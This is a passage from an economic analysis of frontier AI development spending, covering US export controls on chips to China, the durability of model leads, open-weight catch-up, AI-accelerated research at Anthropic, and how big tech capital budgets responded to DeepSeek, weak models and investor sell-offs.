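The motive in these cases is closer to insurance than to racing. In June 2026 the American government required Anthropic to obtain licences before giving any foreigner access to its two most advanced models. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it withdrew the models worldwide, and international access to the more widely used one returned only on July 1. Woodward and Rogoyski compare this to satellite navigation. The United States could deny other countries GPS, so Europe and China built their own systems and Russia revived an old one,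 at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. A country insuring itself this way needs a system good enough to rely on, so it has no reason to spend more each time an American developer trains a larger model.

### How export controls change the contest

Export controls make compute more expensive for Chinese developers than for American ones, and Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia gives some idea of the difference. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the site has the computing capacity of 81,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, and cost $6.4 billion. That is about $79,000 for the equivalent of one H100. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Horinger's capacity at just 7% of that of Colossus 2, which it describes as the world's largest AI data centre. Horinger's power, however, is 170 megawatts, about 18% of the 946 megawatts that Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers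 ranked by power capacity, 2026* gives for Colossus 2. (By power, a site that Amazon built for Anthropic is slightly larger.)

At the consultancy's price of nearly $40 billion a gigawatt, Colossus 2 would have cost about $33,000 per H100-equivalent. By this rough calculation, compute at Horinger costs almost two and a half times as much. One site can't represent a whole country, and Späth's national figures show a smaller gap: the United States has about three quarters of the world's AI computing capacity and China has 15%. Even so, if compute decides the contest, an American developer's closest rivals are other American developers.

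Contest theory predicts that controls which raise only one side's costs will usually reduce spending on both sides, which is called the discouragement effect. If each country is treated as a single bidder, doubling one side's costs halves total spending in an all-pay auction but cuts it by only about a ninth in a Tullock contest. Effective controls should therefore allow the United States to spend less on racing China, although American developers would still race one another.

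The result changes if the Chinese government wants a fixed amount of compute, such as enough to run its armed forces and essential services without foreign chips. Doubling the price would then double its spending. Controls also give China a reason to fund its own chip industry. In the all-pay auction, however, a bidder that only matches its rival's costs still expects no profit, so a company would have little reason to invest unless it could overtake the leader. A government might invest anyway, because the investment would eliminate the leader's expected profit or end its own dependence on foreign suppliers.

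There are signs of both responses. Anthropic cites a forecast that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027, which suggests that the controls are holding China back. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of advanced memory in 2028, its output would be about 11% of Nvidia's. With supply this limited, extra money can't buy much more compute soon, so it is more likely to go into factories. But China was already subsidising chipmakers before the controls, so the controls can't be the only reason for that spending.

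Beijing has also been willing to make compute more expensive for its own companies. According to Baker McKenzie, the American government began reviewing exports of Nvidia's H200 chip to China case by case in January 2026, after previously presuming that it would refuse them. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* adds that exports couldn't exceed half the computing power of the equivalent chips shipped to American customers. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028.

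But according to Tom's Hardware, regulators require Chinese buyers to use their H200s inside China, while Beijing has told its technology companies to use Nvidia hardware only in their operations abroad. Nvidia no longer counts on any data-centre revenue from China. A government that mainly wanted to train the best model as soon as possible would have little reason to reject these chips. Beijing's choice makes more sense if it wants a domestic chip industry and is willing to let its developers fall further behind in the meantime.

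The American government also restricted Chinese companies' access to chips abroad, under a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies using data centres in third countries to get around existing controls. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers anywhere in the world now need a licence to provide advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to supply significant computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries.

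The threshold is a total processing performance (a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in each operation) of 12 million. That equals about 760 H100s, less than 1% of the capacity at Horinger. When data centres are linked, the threshold applies to their combined total. The rule also requires licences to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies.

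The rule could raise Chinese developers' training costs or push them towards domestic chips. It could also free some chips for American developers that Chinese companies would otherwise have rented. Data centres that already provide significant computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain a licence, until mid-February 2027, so the effect on spending may not be visible before then.

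## Whether the leader takes most of the market

Rivalry can explain very large training budgets only if the leading developer earns much more than the ones behind it. AI could become a winner-take-all market, in which one company makes nearly all the profit. It could have a few profitable firms, as Amodei forecast, whose models are good enough that they can all charge well above the cost of serving customers. Or models could become interchangeable, so that customers buy the cheapest and prices fall to about the cost of running the models. Coming first is worth most in a winner-take-all market and almost nothing if models are interchangeable.

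### How long a lead lasts

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI models, into one score. According to Epoch AI, the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. OpenAI's o1 held the record from December 2024. Google DeepMind took it on March 31, 2025, with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and OpenAI took it back 16 days later with o3. Each new record beat the last by only two or three points, and the margins of error overlapped.

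The lead was still changing hands in 2026. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first with 166 points, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that by October 23 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had tied GPT-6 Astra, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon was close behind with 166. They also gave Fable 5.1 a score of 166, two points more than Lee did, so small revisions to the index can be as large as the gap between the leaders.

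At 14 points a year, a two-point lead is about seven weeks of progress. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, found that the top models were similarly close a year earlier. The ten best, which included some from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, were within 0.2 units of one another, a gap of about four months of progress on a scale where scores rise by 0.55 units a year.

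Which model leads also depends on the task. When GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall score, it led in mathematics, but Fable 5.1 was three points ahead of it in software engineering.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Any cloud company can run an open-weight model, so competition keeps its price close to the cost of running it. A developer can charge much more only while its model is clearly better than the open-weight ones.

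Epoch AI once estimated that the best open-weight models were an average of three months behind the best closed ones. For January to May 2026, it estimated a lag of four months and an average gap of 8 points on its index. The index usually takes nearly seven months to rise 8 points, so four months may understate the lag. In the most recent estimate, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated on December 3 that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days.

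The measured lag of open models depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* reports a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Developers can tune a model to public tests, so the longer lag is probably closer to what customers experience. Open-weight models also trail by more in cybersecurity than on the general index. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that a British government institute put the cybersecurity lag at four to seven months, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a similar figure for October.

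A developer therefore has between three and ten months to profit from an advance before anyone can download a model that matches it. If the advance earns an extra $500 million a month while it is exclusive, a three-month lead is worth $1.5 billion and a ten-month lead is worth $5 billion. Developers would spend much less on the same improvement if they expected rivals to match it in three months rather than ten.

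### How fast the cost of catching up falls

Followers can catch up cheaply because of algorithmic progress. Ho and colleagues estimate its speed with the formula

*C* = *k* · ln *F* + *b*,

where *C* is a model's capability, *F* is the compute used to train it, *k* measures how much extra compute helps and *b* is the quality of the methods. To find *k*, they compared models of different sizes that the same developer had trained in the same way. Only three groups of models had enough data, all of them from Meta's Llama series, and the average *k* was 0.168. They then used this value to work out *b* for other models and found that it rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable ones. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

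This estimate is very uncertain. It ranges from no improvement to a factor of 50, depending on which Llama group *k* comes from. The central estimate rises to nine if Ho and colleagues follow the models with the best methods instead of the most capable ones.

A later analysis of models released between 2023 and 2025 measures catching up directly. For a given benchmark score, it starts with the first model to reach that score and adds each later model that reached it with less training compute than any before. A line through those models shows how fast the required compute fell. Across different scores, it fell by a mean factor of about 60 a year and a median factor of 16.

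Ho and colleagues estimate how much the leaders' own methods improved, and they leave out distilled models. The later analysis includes them because a follower benefits from saving compute whether it uses its own ideas or a rival's output. That analysis also selects the model that used the least compute at each score, so a few models with underestimated compute could make the fall in compute look too steep.

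One critic objected that the result depended on inefficient models, but later withdrew that point. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model and xAI's Grok 3 are widely thought to have used a lot of compute to make up for weaker methods. If an inefficient model is the first to reach a score, almost any successor will look like a breakthrough. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for instance, reached the same band as Grok 3 about a week later with far less compute. But removing the Llama model and Grok 3 lowered the average only from about 60 to 44 and left the median at 16.

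A more serious problem is that the estimates for individual scores range from a factor of two to a factor of 30,000. Newer models may also do better because their developers tuned them to the tests, or because the models use more compute on each answer, which training compute doesn't capture. The analysis's author settled on an overall estimate of 20, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 200. The critic's own forecast implied a similar figure, about 13.

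Suppose a training run needs $1 billion of compute today. If the compute needed to match it falls by a factor of six in a year, matching it then would cost about $170 million, even if chips didn't get any cheaper. The cost would be about $60 million at a factor of 16 and $17 million at a factor of 60. At any of these rates, an old model gives its developer little protection from competitors.

### Whether small budgets converge on large ones

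Gundlach and colleagues argued in 2025 that models from developers with small, constant budgets would eventually perform almost as well as models from developers whose spending grew exponentially. Both benefit from better chips and algorithms. The richer developer improves faster, but on a test with a maximum score it soon has little left to gain, and the poorer one catches up.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, shows that the conclusion depends on how one measures capability. Suppose two developers' models each fail 40% of tasks today. The failure rate halves every year for the developer with a constant budget and falls by two thirds every year for the one with a growing budget.

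| Years from now | Failures, constant budget | Failures, growing budget | Difference in percentage points | Ratio of failure rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 20% | 13.3% | 6.7 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 5% | 1.5% | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 1.25% | 0.16% | 1.1 | 7.6 |

After five years both models pass almost every task, but one fails nearly eight times as often as the other. That difference may not matter to a customer who checks each result, though it would matter a great deal to one who wants software to run unattended through hundreds of steps.

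Fogelson and colleagues prove that the gap between developers always closes eventually on a measure with an upper limit. On a smoothly growing measure without one, the gap closes only if the measure grows more slowly than log(log *C*), where *C* is now effective compute, meaning training compute adjusted for better chips and methods. Very few useful measures grow that slowly. If one developer's effective compute grows tenfold a year and another's grows thirtyfold, then over five years log₁₀ *C* rises by 5 for the first and about 7.4 for the second, and the gap in log₁₀ *C* keeps widening. Neither the length of task a model can complete nor the number of nines in its reliability (99%, 99.9% and so on) has an upper limit.

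The capability scale of Ho and colleagues also has no upper limit and rises with the logarithm of compute. With their value of *k*, a developer that kept its training compute constant while the leaders tripled theirs every year would fall about four months further behind each year. The meek-models argument therefore gives good reason to expect low-priced competition in routine work, such as summarising documents, but little reason to expect it in long, difficult projects, where the leaders may earn their highest margins.

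### More developers near the top

*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) tests for convergence with data from LM Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. LM Arena uses the votes to give models ratings like those of chess players. The data cover 422 models from 59 organisations between March 2024 and September 2026.

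From July 2024 to September 2026, the rating gap between the top model and the tenth-ranked one shrank by 53%, the gap to the 20th by 61%, and the gap to the 50th by 66%. Leading developers often release several similar models, which could narrow these gaps without any new competition, but the number of developers within 100 points of the leader also grew 2.4-fold. The ratings have no upper limit, so the convergence can't be the result of models nearing a maximum score, as it could be on a test marked out of 100. It could still come partly from voters, who may struggle to tell two very good answers apart.

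Raman and colleagues found that for every 10 points by which a developer trailed the best rival in a category such as coding or mathematics, its next model gained an extra 4.8 points there. This held after they adjusted for overall strength. But some relative strengths and weaknesses persisted. In 29 of the 104 combinations of developer and category they followed, the developer was either better than its overall strength would suggest in every quarter or worse in every quarter.

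Raman and colleagues also built a contest model that accounts for both findings, in which developers divide their investment among several abilities and try to win as many comparisons as possible. Diminishing returns help those behind catch up, because the leader gains less from each extra dollar. Developers with different natural strengths can keep their specialities even when they compete on the same leaderboard. The data fit this account but don't show that leaderboards caused the convergence.

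### What developers with more compute gain

Imitation may not be enough to overtake a leader with far more compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and examines whether a developer with a tenth of the compute could make up the difference.

A company short of compute could try to invent better methods, and the shortage gives it a reason to. But researchers need a lot of compute to test whether an idea works at scale, and some inventions help large training runs more than small ones. The leaders also pay more. Junior researchers earn about twice as much at OpenAI and Anthropic as at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living.

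Copying an advance is quicker than making it first. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model of protein structure, within seven months of its release, and several developers matched OpenAI's first reasoning model within months. But the leader keeps improving while a follower works out the method and trains its own model. The leader can also copy the follower's ideas. MiniMax and Zhipu AI still spend much more on experiments than on their final training runs, so copying hasn't eliminated their research costs.

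Distillation helps followers most, because a leader has no better model to learn from. Epoch AI thinks it could reduce the compute followers need several-fold. Researchers have distilled DeepSeek's R1 model with about 4 billion tokens of its output, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude. However, the model trained on this output has to be fairly large to perform well. R1 scored 79.8% on a difficult mathematics test, while a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. A leader can also limit distillation by refusing to sell access to its best model.

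As a rough check, the formula from Ho and colleagues implies that if both sides' compute grows at the same rate, a tenfold disadvantage lowers capability by 0.168 × ln 10, or about 0.39 units, which is roughly eight months of progress. The estimate ranges from six to ten months, depending on which Llama group is used to estimate *k*. Open-weight developers, many of them Chinese companies with much less compute, trail by about four months on the Epoch index, which is the gap the formula predicts for developers with a third of the leaders' compute. Distillation could explain why the gap is smaller than eight months, though some of these developers may have more than a tenth of the leaders' compute.

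Leaders might also benefit from their users, whose requests and corrections can help to train the next model. There is little public evidence about how large this benefit is. If it were decisive, OpenAI, which had the most revenue at the start of 2026, should have pulled further ahead, but Anthropic overtook it within months. Serving many users also exposes a model to distillation, which gives some of the benefit to competitors.

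The cost of entry protects the leaders as a group more than it protects any one of them. Many more developers are now within 100 rating points of the top, but the record holders on the Epoch index named above all came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic.

### AI that speeds up its own developer's research

A lead could become permanent if a better model sped up its developer's research. The best evidence on this comes from METR, a group that evaluates AI models, which studied Anthropic from inside the company for 11 weeks in 2026. METR's staff conducted about 15 interviews with employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute and the use of AI.

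METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). In METR's main measurement, scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index were rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the speed-up. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of it, in which case AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

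Readers can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. This suggests Anthropic thinks its rivals could copy at least some of what it has learned.

Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling research output. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that training compute is still growing at its old rate, so methods have to improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress. If researchers' work and experimental compute matter equally, and compute doesn't grow any faster, the amount of work has to rise by the square of that speedup, or four to nine times. New ideas also get harder to find, so she thinks the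 necessary increase may now be about tenfold. Kwa (2026), also at METR, started from Anthropic's staff adding eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, and estimated that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output, though some of his colleagues disagree. His estimate is for an earlier period and covers fewer uses of AI, so it doesn't contradict Cotra's.

For the lead to last, Anthropic would have to speed up more than its competitors. METR's estimate for all developers' models together is 1.4 times the earlier rate, but this doesn't prove that the others are slower. METR thinks that Anthropic's past scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or that other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. OpenAI and Google can also use their own models for research. In October, after a year of faster progress, Anthropic was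 level with OpenAI on the public index.

Public scores may understate a lead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the acceleration is clear only when the data include models that Anthropic hasn't released. If a developer keeps its best model for its own research, competitors also can't distil it.

Whether a lead grows depends on whether faster research adds to it more quickly than imitation reduces it. Suppose a developer is six months ahead and its rivals close half of any gap within a year. Its lead will grow only if it gains more than three months on them each year in other ways, by advancing more than 25% faster. A twofold speed-up that rivals didn't share would easily be enough. METR found that AI couldn't yet make major contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers saw early signs that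 it soon might. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged that Anthropic's models of July 2026 may already have passed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

### What customers buy

Customers have spread their business more widely as models have converged. Raman and colleagues examined data from OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many companies' models. They measured concentration by the effective number of model developers, which is one divided by the sum of the squared market shares. Four developers with equal shares count as four, but if one has 70% and the others have 10% each, they count as only 1.9. The effective number rose 2.7-fold between January 2025 and August 2026.

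Many OpenRouter customers use models rated below the leader. Models within 150 rating points of the leader received 70% of the tokens, and a model 150 points behind would lose to the leader in about 70% of votes. But these customers have chosen a service that makes switching easy, and Epoch AI notes that most people who use Claude probably don't use it through OpenRouter. Large companies with long contracts may switch much less.

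Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, think the open-weight models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow. They report that Fireworks, which runs open models for customers, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day in August, twice the volume of OpenAI's service for software developers at the end of March. The dates differ by almost five months, and a token from an open model usually sells for much less, so the comparison is weak evidence about revenue.

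Gundlach and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the price of reaching a given benchmark score was falling five- to tenfold a year, after allowing for the number of tokens each model used. Costs have fallen too, so profit margins are a better test than prices of whether models have become interchangeable. Anthropic's gross margin was about 85% in the first half of 2026, so it charged customers more than six times what it cost to serve them, even though anyone could download a model that was only months behind.

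Revenue doesn't fit a winner-take-all market either. At the start of 2026 OpenAI's annualised revenue was about twice Anthropic's, but by July Anthropic's was nearly twice OpenAI's. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, put OpenAI's revenue growth at three to four times a year and Anthropic's at ten times. OpenAI's revenue still rose over those months, whereas in a winner-take-all market it should have started to shrink.

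The evidence therefore best fits a market with a few profitable firms, if profit is measured before research costs. The gap between first and second place was still large in July, at around $30 billion of annual revenue, but it doesn't seem to come from having the highest overall score. By October the two companies' best models were level on the general index. Anthropic's strength in software engineering may matter more than its overall score to the businesses that pay the most.

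Developers may be competing mainly to stay in the leading group. A company that falls six months behind has to compete with models that anyone can run at cost, so it could lose most of its margin even if no single rival takes the market. If four developers can afford to compete but only three can earn high margins, contest theory predicts that developers will spend heavily to secure one of those three places, even if all three are equally profitable.

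## How spending has responded to bad news, rivals and lenders

Bad news offers a way to test developers' motives for spending. A company that spends for the expected return should cut its budget when disappointing results lower that return. A company that spends mainly to stay in the leading group should maintain its budget until its rivals cut theirs. If easy money drives the spending, budgets should follow the terms on which companies can borrow and sell shares. A company betting on transformative AI would also keep spending after a bad quarter, so steady spending can't distinguish that motive from rivalry.

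### DeepSeek's cheap model

In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that seemed to rival the best American ones at a fraction of the cost. DeepSeek put the cost at about $6 million, which American executives and analysts took to cover computing but not other development work. On January 27 Nvidia's shares fell by just under 17%. The $593 billion loss in market value was the largest one-day loss for any company on Wall Street, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss*.

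The four largest American spenders did not cut back. The Irish Times' *Big Tech lines up over $300bn in AI spending for 2025* (2025) put their combined plans for 2025 at more than $320 billion, up from $246 billion in 2024. But two of them had announced their plans before Nvidia's shares fell.

| Company | Spent in 2024, $ billion | Plan for 2025, $ billion | Announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | – | 80 (year to June 2025) | Before the fall |
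| Meta | 40 | up to 65 | Before the fall |
| Alphabet | 53 | 75 | After |
| Amazon | 77 | more than 100 | After |

Alphabet's spending plan was 29% higher than Wall Street expected (Babu and Lamba, 2025, *Microsoft pulls back from more data center leases in US and Europe*). That figure compares the plan with analysts' forecasts, so it doesn't show whether Alphabet had changed its own plan because of DeepSeek.

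The news was also ambiguous, because a cheap rival threatens profit margins but cheaper methods let a developer get more from each dollar of compute. The Irish Times' *Microsoft, Meta defend hefty AI spending after DeepSeek stuns tech world* (2025) reports that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, predicted "exponentially more demand" as AI became more efficient. Sundar Pichai made a similar argument for Alphabet. If they were right, the price elasticity of demand was above 1, and a company that cared only about profit would have spent more. In a pure contest for a fixed prize, a saving that every developer shares leaves total spending unchanged. The 30% increase for 2025 therefore fits the returns view at least as well as the rivalry view.

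Some investors kept funding AI developers too. *Two Anthropics* (Dubach, 2026) reports that the venture capital firm Lightspeed sent Anthropic the first $1 billion of a $3.5 billion investment on the day Nvidia's shares fell. The companies may have agreed on the terms earlier, so the timing is only weak evidence of Lightspeed's confidence.

### Two disappointing models

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Many reviewers thought it was only modestly better than its predecessor for a much higher price, and it trailed the newer reasoning models in mathematics and coding. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) cites an estimate that GPT-4.5 cost about $500 million to train, roughly five times as much as GPT-4. GPT-5, which followed in August, used less compute for its initial training and relied more on later training.

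OpenAI, a private company, doesn't publish spending guidance, but its commitments kept growing. In January 2025 it had launched the Stargate data-centre project with SoftBank and Oracle, which planned to invest $100 billion at first. In October it agreed to buy an additional $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft, according to Microsoft (2025). The poor reception of GPT-4.5 may have changed what OpenAI bought compute for without reducing how much it bought. Such a change wouldn't show whether OpenAI was following returns or racing, because either kind of company would shift money from a weak use to a better one.

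Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, and many programmers found the model worse than its test scores suggested. The version Meta had entered on the LM Arena leaderboard was tuned for conversation and differed from the one it released. Later that month Meta raised its spending forecast for 2025 from $60–65 billion to $64–72 billion, citing additional data centres and more expensive hardware. By October 2026 its forecast for 2026 was about twice as high.

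The discouragement effect would have led a developer that had clearly fallen behind to spend less. Meta spent more, which makes sense if it thought it could still catch up, or if falling out of the leading group would do it serious harm. But Meta also uses AI to choose which advertisements people see. Jim Tierney, a fund manager at AllianceBernstein, said this brought a measurable return, in a Financial Times article that The Irish Times reprinted in February 2025. Llama 4's failure did not reduce that income, so Meta could have had a commercial reason to keep buying chips even if it had given up on leading in language models.

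### Microsoft's cancelled leases

Microsoft came closest to cutting back. In February 2025 analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen reported that Microsoft had cancelled leases for "a couple of hundred megawatts" of American data-centre capacity, according to Fortune (2025). A month later they raised the figure to 2 gigawatts in the United States and Europe over six months, more than twice the power of SpaceX's Colossus 2. DatacenterDynamics noted that this total included deferrals as well as cancellations.

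TD Cowen said Microsoft cut back because it had more capacity on the way than its demand forecast required and because it had decided not to support some additional training work for OpenAI. A company that spends to earn a return would cut back for either reason. The analysts relied on checks with suppliers. Microsoft said only that it might "strategically pace or adjust" its infrastructure in some areas, and it kept its $80 billion budget for the year.

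Babu and Lamba report that, according to TD Cowen, Microsoft's rivals took over some of the space it gave up, with Google doing so outside the United States and Meta within it. If companies were simply matching one another, Google and Meta should have eased off when Microsoft did. Companies seeking ordinary profit would take the vacant sites, but so would contestants in races where one competitor's retreat makes extra spending more effective. However, Google and Meta may have used the sites in place of others they would have rented anyway. Alphabet had set its $75 billion budget the month before.

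The retreat didn't last. In January 2025 Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said spending would grow more slowly in the fiscal year starting that July than in the year before, but in October she said it would grow faster. Spending in the latest quarter was $34.9 billion, 54% more than in the last quarter of 2024. Hood told analysts she had thought Microsoft would catch up, but she now expected a shortage of capacity until at least June 2026.

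Microsoft slowed its spending when it expected to have too much capacity and sped it up when orders exceeded its forecast, as the returns view predicts. But many of those orders came from OpenAI, whose own spending may depend on rivalry.

### Investors object to the spending

Shareholders began to object more strongly in 2026. In February Alphabet announced a budget of up to $185 billion for the year, about double the 2025 level, and Amazon announced $200 billion. *Big Tech’s $630 billion AI spree now rivals Sweden’s economy, unsettling investors* (Angelo, 2026) reports that Amazon's figure was well above Wall Street's estimates. By July both companies had raised their plans by about $20 billion. Higher component prices may explain part of the increase, but neither company cut its budget to satisfy investors.

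The next sell-off, in October, was larger. Meta's shares fell 3% despite strong earnings, after it raised its spending outlook (Moadel, 2026, *Meta Falls 3% as Higher AI Spending Outlook Overshadows Earnings Beat*). On October 29 Alphabet lost nearly $500 billion in market value (Miller, 2026, *Google parent Alphabet suffers nearly $500B Wall Street wipeout*). The next day Nasdaq 100 companies together lost more than $1 trillion, although Quiroz-Gutierrez attributes part of that fall to a poor forecast from the chipmaker Intel.

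Alphabet's loss in market value was more than twice its capital budget for 2026. Even if investors had decided that all of that spending was wasted, it wouldn't explain the full loss. They must also have lowered their expectations for later years, or for the rest of the business. EconoTimes' *Alphabet Shares Slide Nearly 13% as Capital Spending Outpaces Cash Flow* (2026) points to advertising revenue, which was below estimates. Google's cloud revenue, by contrast, had grown 103% in a year.

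Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon all indicated that week that they would keep spending, according to *Wall Street jitters deepen on doubts over AI spending* (Kitson, 2026). They announced these plans along with the results that caused their share prices to fall, so the plans are weaker evidence of determination than if they had come after the falls. The companies' next full set of results will be a better test. Investors also have limited power over some companies. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of Meta's votes, so a lower share price affects Meta's budget mainly by making it harder to raise money or to pay staff in shares.

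A company's spending forecast can also change without any change in investment. In July 2026 Microsoft lowered its forecast for the calendar year to about $175 billion after it extended the assumed life of its data centres from 15 to 25 years. Under accounting rules, the longer life moved some future leases into a category that does not count as capital expenditure. Microsoft said its investment plans were otherwise unchanged, so the lower figure was not a response to investors or to a rival.

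### When every company sees the same demand

Rivals' budgets usually rise together, which could happen because the companies are racing or because each is responding only to its own customers. In October 2026 Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon all reported strong demand for AI alongside their heavy spending, as Chittum describes.

Suppose two companies each set a budget of

*B* = *aD* + *bR*,

where *D* is the demand they both expect, *R* is the other company's budget, and *b* measures how strongly each responds to its rival. If both companies behave the same way, *B* equals *R*, and the equation becomes *B* = *aD*/(1 − *b*).

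If *a* is ½ and *b* is 0, neither company reacts to the other, and each spends half of *D*. If *a* is ¼ and *b* is ½, each increases its budget by 50 cents for every extra dollar its rival spends, but each still spends half of *D*. In both cases, when expected demand rises from $200 billion to $300 billion, each budget goes from $100 billion to $150 billion, so no amount of data on budgets rising together could distinguish the two.

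We can estimate *b*, the amount a company changes its budget for each dollar of change in its rival's, from an event that directly affects only one of them. Suppose a late delivery forces one company to spend $10 billion less and demand stays the same. The other company's budget won't change if *b* is 0, and will fall by $5 billion if *b* is ½. This works only if the delay doesn't affect the second company in any other way, for example by freeing up chips that it can buy.

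None of the episodes above meets these conditions well. DeepSeek's model affected everyone at once. Llama 4 was a problem for Meta alone, but Meta didn't reduce its spending, so its rivals had no cutback to respond to. Microsoft's cancelled leases come closest, but its total budget stayed the same and the cancellations freed sites where its rivals could build.

Demand may also conceal rivalry. Microsoft's *b* could be 0 even if a race between OpenAI and other developers had raised its *D*.

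### Drugs and disk drives

Economists met the same difficulty in older industries. In *Racing to Invest?* (1994), Iain Cockburn and Rebecca Henderson used internal records from ten large drug companies to test whether a company invested more in a field of research when its rivals did. A discovery about heart disease can attract every company to the field at once, so total research budgets would have been poor evidence of a race. They examined individual research programmes and accounted for changes in scientific opportunity. They found only a weak link between rivals' investment and a company's own, and little evidence of a race. A company tended to succeed when its rivals did, which suggests that the companies were learning from one another.

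In *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race* (1997), Josh Lerner studied makers of hard disk drives from 1971 to 1988. He compared how densely each company's drives stored data, then looked at which companies went on to introduce better ones. Companies behind the leader were more likely to improve their drives than the leader was. This is the opposite of the discouragement effect, but it fits models in which a leader gains less from a new product because it replaces some of the leader's own sales.

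Meta's response to Llama 4 resembles that of the trailing firms in Lerner's study. Raman and colleagues found a similar pattern on LM Arena, where developers that trailed in a category improved more with their next model. But a company with an outdated product has more room to improve and more to copy, so it may catch up without spending more or thinking about its rivals. Lerner's results also concern new products rather than budgets.

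The drug study is closer to the question about AI spending, and it found little racing. But several patented drugs for the same illness can all be profitable for years, whereas an AI model may lose its high margin within months of a better one appearing. So although Cockburn and Henderson's result gives good reason to doubt that rivals' matching budgets prove a race in AI, it is weak evidence that no race exists.

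### Suppliers that pay their customers

According to the financial-boom view, companies spend because money is available on terms that hide the risk. This could happen even if nobody believed in a race or in high returns. The strongest evidence for this view is that some suppliers of compute also finance the developers that buy it.

Grogan describes a loop in which a cloud company buys shares in a developer, the developer spends the money on that company's cloud, and the larger computing bill helps to justify a higher share price in the next funding round. An investor that also sells the computing has less reason than an ordinary investor to press the developer to keep its computing bill down. Amazon invested $8 billion in Anthropic in 2023 and 2024, and by February 2026 it valued its stake at $60.6 billion, partly using internal models. Microsoft has invested roughly $13 billion in OpenAI.

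Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in a developer, which spends it all on computing that costs the cloud company $6 billion to provide. The cloud company has given up $6 billion for shares priced at $10 billion, so it loses money only if the shares turn out to be worth less than $6 billion. It can therefore accept a price that an outside investor would reject.

But the discount exists only if the machines would otherwise stand idle. If another customer would have paid $10 billion for the same computing, the cloud company has given up $10 billion. Microsoft reported in July 2026 that demand still exceeded its capacity, so it could presumably have sold other customers much of the computing that OpenAI used.

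Microsoft's accounts suggest that the loop matters more for future revenue than for current revenue. Customers other than frontier developers provided nearly 90% of its $214 billion of cloud revenue in the year to June 2026. Its backlog of signed commercial contracts is less diversified, having grown 84% in a year to $678 billion, but only 25% excluding OpenAI. The entire backlog was about $368 billion a year earlier, so the part without OpenAI can't exceed about $460 billion. OpenAI must therefore account for at least about $217 billion, or nearly a third of the total.

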